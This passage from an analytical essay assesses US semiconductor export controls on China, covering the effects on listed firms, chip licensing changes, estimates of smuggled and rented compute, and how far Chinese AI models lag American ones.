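Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) report the largest effects on Chinese companies in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, a study from the American research organisation MITRE. Using data from 2012 to 2024, they compared 149 companies that BIS had listed with similar Chinese companies that it had not. After listing, revenue fell by 58 percent relative to the comparison group, total assets by 36 percent and employment by 33 percent. They found no significant change in solvency, a company's ability to cover its debts, and concluded that listing shrinks companies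 but does not usually close them.

This is weaker evidence about Allen's claim that Washington wanted to put listed organisations out of business than it seems. Albertson and colleagues included only companies with at least three years of accounts after listing, so their sample excludes any that collapsed quickly. Their data end in 2024 and so cover very little of what happened to companies listed after October 2022. They also can't tell whether a listed company moved its business into a new subsidiary, in which case some of the lost revenue would appear in the subsidiary's accounts.

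SMIC's results differ greatly from the average. BIS listed the company in December 2020, and it has since reported record revenue. Its growth and the average finding can both be true, since SMIC had state support and many customers with no other supplier, and it might have grown faster without the listing.

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, compared American suppliers whose Chinese customers BIS had put on its restricted lists with American companies of similar size in the same industry that sold to other Chinese customers. The affected suppliers' share prices fell by 2.5 percent more than expected, an average loss of $857 million per supplier and a total of about $130 billion across 156 suppliers. Their revenue fell by 8.6 percent, and they didn't find replacement customers within three years.

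The listed Chinese companies adjusted better. They formed new links with Chinese suppliers, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. But Crosignani and colleagues count supplier relationships, so a Chinese company that replaces an American toolmaker with a local one has the same number of suppliers even if the new machine is ten years behind.

Lower sales do not necessarily lead to less research. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* studied 30 American and allied chip companies and found no substantial evidence that the controls had hurt their innovation. This fits the New York Fed finding that affected suppliers cut jobs but did not significantly cut investment.

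### Do controls speed up substitution?

Critics say the controls push China to make products it used to buy. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argues that they "turbocharged" Chinese efforts to stop using American tools, and CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* makes a similar case about the whole industry. The best statistical support concerns an older policy, a 2007 American rule on goods with military uses, which Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*. BIS had planned to control 77 product categories but dropped 18, so the researchers could compare Chinese companies that had imported the controlled goods with those that had imported the dropped ones.

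Companies that lost access raised their research spending by 49 percent and their patent applications by 41 percent. Their Chinese suppliers' patenting in the controlled technologies more than quadrupled. Yet the companies' imports of the controlled goods from all countries stayed far below their earlier level, so other foreign sellers had not made up the loss. The comparison isn't perfect, because BIS dropped the 18 categories partly on the grounds that they mattered less to the Chinese military. Patents are also a poor guide to whether anyone has built a working substitute. The 2007 rule was much narrower than the October 7 controls.

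Evidence from recent years is less favourable to the critics. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, matched Chinese companies on the Entity List with similar unlisted ones between 2015 and 2022 and found that listing did not increase research spending, in total or relative to company size. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) reports that American patent filings in China fell by 12 to 40 percent in restricted fields compared with other fields, which suggests that less foreign knowledge was reaching China. These results may differ from earlier ones because a company that loses one imported part has a clear problem to work on, while a listed company can also lose the revenue it needs to fund that work.

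Allen answered the critics in his Senate testimony. China rose fastest in solar cells and electric cars, where the United States had no export controls and sometimes helped. Tesla, for example, built up Chinese suppliers that now also serve its competitors. In chips, he said, Chinese progress has depended on how difficult each technology is, and controls reversed progress in NAND memory and phone chips. He accepts that controls made Beijing and Chinese companies want substitutes more, but that doesn't mean they can make them.

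The solar and car examples refute the claim that selling freely to China always slows Chinese competitors. They can't show that controls slow those competitors, because a solar cell is much easier to make than an advanced chip, as Allen acknowledges. His YMTC example also supports his critics more than he allows. YMTC started replacing American tools because it feared controls, a year after Washington cut off the telecoms company ZTE. The October 7 controls can't have caused that decision, but wider American policy very likely did.

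In a more recent CSIS report, *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) sides with the critics, arguing that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and that Washington should combine targeted restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation. Wessner and Allen both accept that controls can cause delay. Supporters and critics disagree about how long the delay lasts once China responds. If controls set China back five years but then make it advance 25 percent faster than it otherwise would, it needs 20 years to recover the loss. If they double its speed, it needs only five. Nobody has measured how much the October 7 controls have changed China's speed.

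### Degrading, freezing and slowing

Measuring the effect of the controls would require knowing how China would have developed without them, and nobody knows that. Company cases compare China with its own past, so a company that advances looks unharmed even if it would have advanced further without the controls. The statistical studies compare restricted companies with unrestricted ones, but the controls on chip plants applied to the whole country, and the companies counted as unrestricted may also have been harmed or helped by the controls.

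Earlier measures also make it harder to isolate the effect of the October 2022 controls. SMIC reportedly ordered an EUV machine in April 2018, and the CSIS study cites a Reuters report that Washington persuaded the Dutch government to cancel the export licence in July 2019. SMIC's trouble in moving beyond 7 nm is probably due more to that decision than to anything BIS did in October 2022.

The forecast that the controls would degrade Chinese chipmaking was wrong about SMIC, whose best process is better in 2026 than it was in 2022. It may have been right about YMTC for a while. It doesn't hold for the industry as a whole, since Bonnet and colleagues found no large or lasting fall in China's share of world chip production, which rose sharply during 2023. They couldn't separate advanced chips from older ones, so their finding reflects the industry's size more than its technical level.

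"Frozen" describes SMIC more closely, since Allen says it has been "stuck" at 7 nm for years. But SMIC has made a good deal of progress within that node, and N+3 is the third version of its 7 nm technology. The controls also never froze SMIC at 14 nm, the threshold BIS itself set.

The case that the controls slowed Chinese chipmaking is much stronger. Chinese designers are competing for too few advanced wafers, Chinese toolmakers have lost legal access to American components, and the best Chinese process has about the same transistor density as one TSMC introduced six years earlier. IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* goes further and says that equipment controls significantly set back China's AI chipmaking. That is probably right for the equipment controls as a whole, including the EUV ban. It is still unclear how much of the delay the October 7 controls added,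 because the stockpiles and the nine-month gap before Japan's controls weakened them at first.

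## What chip counts, model tests and developers' statements show about AI

China makes too few advanced chips, so its AI developers have bought, smuggled and rented them since 2022. How many they could get depended heavily on American policy, which by the end of 2025 was no longer the fixed barrier Allen had described.

### From the A800 to the H200

Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to comply with the 2022 controls by slowing the links between chips. The H800 did as many operations per second as the H100 but passed data between chips at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900, which was a mild handicap. DeepSeek, an AI developer in Hangzhou, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, then built R1, the model that made it famous, from V3.

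In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its export controls to both chips. It also blocked sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever their data centres were (McGuire, 2026, *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Council on Foreign Relations). This formally closed the gap Allen had noticed for Chinese data centres in countries such as India.

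Nvidia then designed the H20. Under the 2022 formula, it scores 148 × 16 = 2,368, about 15 percent of the H100's score, but its fast memory makes it useful for running finished models. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025, reversed that decision in July, and in August arranged to take 15 percent of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump approved sales of the H200 in return for 25 percent. The H200 scores about 15,800, nearly seven times as much as the H20 that the administration had blocked eight months earlier.

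The next month, BIS put the new approach into its licensing policy with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Instead of presuming denial, it now considers applications case by case for chips that score below 21,000, more than four times the 2022 threshold. The conditions limit shipments of a product to China to half the volume sold for use in the United States, and require buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users. A limit that rises as the best chips improve is much closer to the old sliding scale than to the fixed floor that Estevez had expected.

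Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. Reuters reported in January 2026 that customs officials had told agents the H200 was not allowed into the country. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of 2 December 2026, describes this as forgoing American chips to drive self-reliance. Low legal sales after mid-2025 are therefore poor evidence that American controls were working, since they partly reflect China's own choice.

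The US tightened its export controls again on 16 November 2026, with a rule that stops Chinese companies from renting large quantities of the chips they are barred from buying. They had been doing so legally through data centres abroad. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule also requires licences to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the commerce secretary saw a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Rhodium Group reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule. Under Biden, the Treasury had been the main opponent of strict controls.

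Even so, the controls have gaps. McGuire points out that American law still allows AI chip sales to Chinese firms inside the United States. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, adds that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Estimates of smuggling vary widely. In June 2025, researchers at CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Nanos and colleagues now think restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run roughly a million of them. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the chips' combined computing power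 could equal that of more than a million H100s.

Part of this estimate comes from a mismatch in trade statistics. Taiwan records where it ships a server and China records where the server was made, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia counts as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's data and an import from Taiwan in China's. China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending. Ordinary servers fall under the same customs code, so Nanos and colleagues also look at prices. Servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary servers.

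Nanos and colleagues call the public trade data "infallible", which is too strong. The data show at least about $11 billion of such shipments in 2026. At $400,000 each, that is 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips if every server holds eight. Most of the 1.5 gigawatts must therefore rest on earlier years, on private sources, and on re-exports from the United States, which they believe are the largest source. SemiAnalysis also sells this kind of data. Large-scale smuggling looks very likely, but the total is one firm's estimate.

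Chinese companies may have gained about as much computing power by renting. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, estimates that they have remote access to foreign computing power equivalent to a million H100s in 2026, and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The forecast dates from October, three weeks before the remote-access rule, so it's probably too high if BIS enforces that rule. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 BIS was still mapping how Chinese firms rented chips, after the release of Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing developer Moonshot, had drawn attention to the practice.

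Allen's warning about smuggling routes was roughly right. But he imagined Chinese cloud companies buying 10 percent more chips than their foreign sites needed and smuggling the surplus home. At that rate, a million smuggled chips would mean ten million more at those sites. If the SemiAnalysis figure is anywhere near right, smugglers must have diverted whole shipments instead. Companies that can use the chips abroad also don't need to smuggle them.

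Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is the most prominent suspected case. BIS added it and six related firms to the Entity List on 23 November 2026 (Liang, *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, 2026). BIS cited a "significant risk" that the firms are or will become involved in diversion. *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that BIS did not say diversion had taken place.

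McGuire, drawing on *New York Times* reporting, says that Megaspeed ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash, yet won Alibaba as its anchor customer and then bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Suppliers needed no licence because Megaspeed was nominally a Singaporean company. Nvidia reportedly stopped selling to it in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it, and BIS took another 17 months to list it. This history fits Allen's worry that BIS would be too slow to keep up with shell companies.

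Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He had resigned in November at the board's request, but Nvidia reinstated him on the 23rd, so reports that call him the former chief executive are out of date. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted any. According to *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (The Korea Times, 2026), he also said the company had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, although Megaspeed had blocked some of its inspections. The Justice Department is still investigating. McGuire thought the most important thing to learn from the hearings was how many chips had gone to China, but Huang gave no number.

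### Huawei, Cambricon and the listed organisations

Chinese designers remain well behind Nvidia. David Feith, a former National Security Council official who supports the controls, wrote in June 2026 that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. He said Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, still lagged Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022.

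Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei also had a stock of older parts that TSMC had unknowingly made for it through intermediaries, a route the October 7 controls were supposed to close. Allen reported in March 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than two million Ascend processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's computing, in this way.

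SMIC's limited capacity constrains Huawei, and so does memory. An AI chip loses much of its speed if data reach it too slowly, so designers surround the processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). South Korean and American firms make nearly all HBM, and BIS restricted its sale to China in December 2024. SemiAnalysis argued in September 2025 that HBM had become Huawei's main bottleneck. Huawei developed its own memory for the 950PR, with an announced speed of 1.6 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100.

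Cambricon did far better than Allen expected. BIS put the company on the Entity List in December 2022, as he had predicted, and it struggled financially for some years. Then in the first half of 2025 it reported revenue of 2.88 billion yuan, more than 40 times the figure a year earlier, and a profit of about 1 billion yuan. The US ban on the H20 and Beijing's pressure to buy Chinese chips probably explain much of this growth, because they gave Chinese designers the customers they had lacked in 2022.

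Several of the 28 organisations that Allen thought Washington wanted to put out of business are still operating. Hygon, which designs processors, increased its revenue by about half in 2024, to 9.2 billion yuan. SenseTime and iFlytek still develop AI models. These are some of the larger companies on the list, so they may have coped better than the rest.

### Rhodium's projections

Rhodium Group has modelled how the total computing power installed in the United States might compare in future with the total available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. In its transactional scenario, Trump lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the large American cloud providers. In its strict scenario, the US government shuts down smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences. The results also depend on how quickly China expands its own chip production.

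| Rhodium Group scenario | US lead in 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese production | 2030, strong Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7x | 5x | 3x |
| Strict enforcement | 12x, up from 6x | 17x | 5x |

These figures are model outputs, and Rhodium Group thinks a muddle between the two policies is more likely than either. The table still helps show where Huang and his critics disagree. If Chinese production stays weak whatever Washington does, the United States would have 17 times China's compute in 2030 under strict enforcement and five times under a transactional policy. But Huang's side argues that tighter controls would speed up Chinese production. If strict enforcement led to the strong expansion, while a transactional policy left production weak, the US lead would be fivefold under either policy.

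### How far behind Chinese models are

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a single Capabilities Index. Every model at the frontier of this index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. More recently, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. That comparison isn't strictly between China and the United States, but a Mozilla report from September, covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, gives the same figure for Chinese open-weight models.

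Four months may slightly understate China's lag. The same Epoch comparison puts the gap at eight index points, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, eight points take almost seven months. The discrepancy may be due to faster progress at the frontier in 2026 or to the method. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that new models arrive in jumps, so the lag depends on whether one compares a Chinese model with the American model just above it, the one just below it, or a smooth line through them all.

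*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-run China Daily, puts the performance gap at about 3 percent. Percentages of a benchmark score are a poor measure of how far apart models are. Eight points is only about 5 percent of GPT-5.2's score of 152 on Epoch's index, but it represents several months of progress at the frontier.

The lag is much larger in some skills. In a test of cyberattack ability by the British and American governments, published in July 2026, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, worked on the study. BIS justified the controls by citing military uses, so this result is more relevant to their purpose than a general average.

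### What Chinese developers say

Chinese developers have complained for years about limited access to chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a July 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek acknowledged that the model knew less about the world than leading closed models because it had used less compute in training. Tencent told investors in November 2025 that it would spend less that year than it had planned because it couldn't get enough AI chips. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while American rivals could devote huge amounts to research.

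Some of these statements may be excuses, since a shortage is a convenient explanation for coming second. Tencent's is the hardest to dismiss, because the company was explaining to its shareholders why it had missed a spending target. None of these developers said they had been unable to build a competitive model.

### Why the lag is only months

*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, an earlier Rhodium study (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), rates the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in chips and cloud computing but at parity with China in AI models. "Parity" is generous to China given Epoch's figures, but it is still odd that a country with perhaps a sixth of the compute is only months behind.

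Better methods explain part of it. Developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computation, so a follower can wait until last year's frontier model becomes affordable. If the compute needed for a given result falls by a constant factor each year, then

lag in years = log(compute ratio) ÷ log(yearly efficiency gain).

A sixfold compute gap implies a lag of about 20 months if efficiency improves threefold each year, or 12 months if it improves sixfold. Both are longer than the seven months Epoch observes, so efficiency can't be the whole explanation.

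National totals also exaggerate the gap in training compute. American companies use much of their compute to serve customers and divide the rest among several rival developers. A Chinese developer that puts a larger share of its chips into one training run can come closer to its American competitors than the sixfold ratio suggests.

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, shortens the lag further because the follower gets some of the benefit of the leader's work with little effort. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. A developer can only distil what its rivals have already released, so distillation is much more useful for following them closely than for overtaking them.

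Rhodium Group already includes rented chips in China's total, which helps explain why the ratio is about six. Without rented chips, smuggled chips and the licensed H200s, the ratio in its model is 12.

Supporters of the controls expect the lag to grow. After DeepSeek's success, CNAS (2025) argued that efficient methods had not made compute less important, because a country with more of it can also run more experiments and serve more users. It also argued that the capability gap should widen as the controls took hold. Epoch's figures don't show the gap widening yet. The remote-access rule could provide a better test. By the formula above, doubling the compute gap from sixfold to 12-fold would add roughly five to eight months to the lag, if BIS enforces the rule and Chinese developers find no other source of chips.
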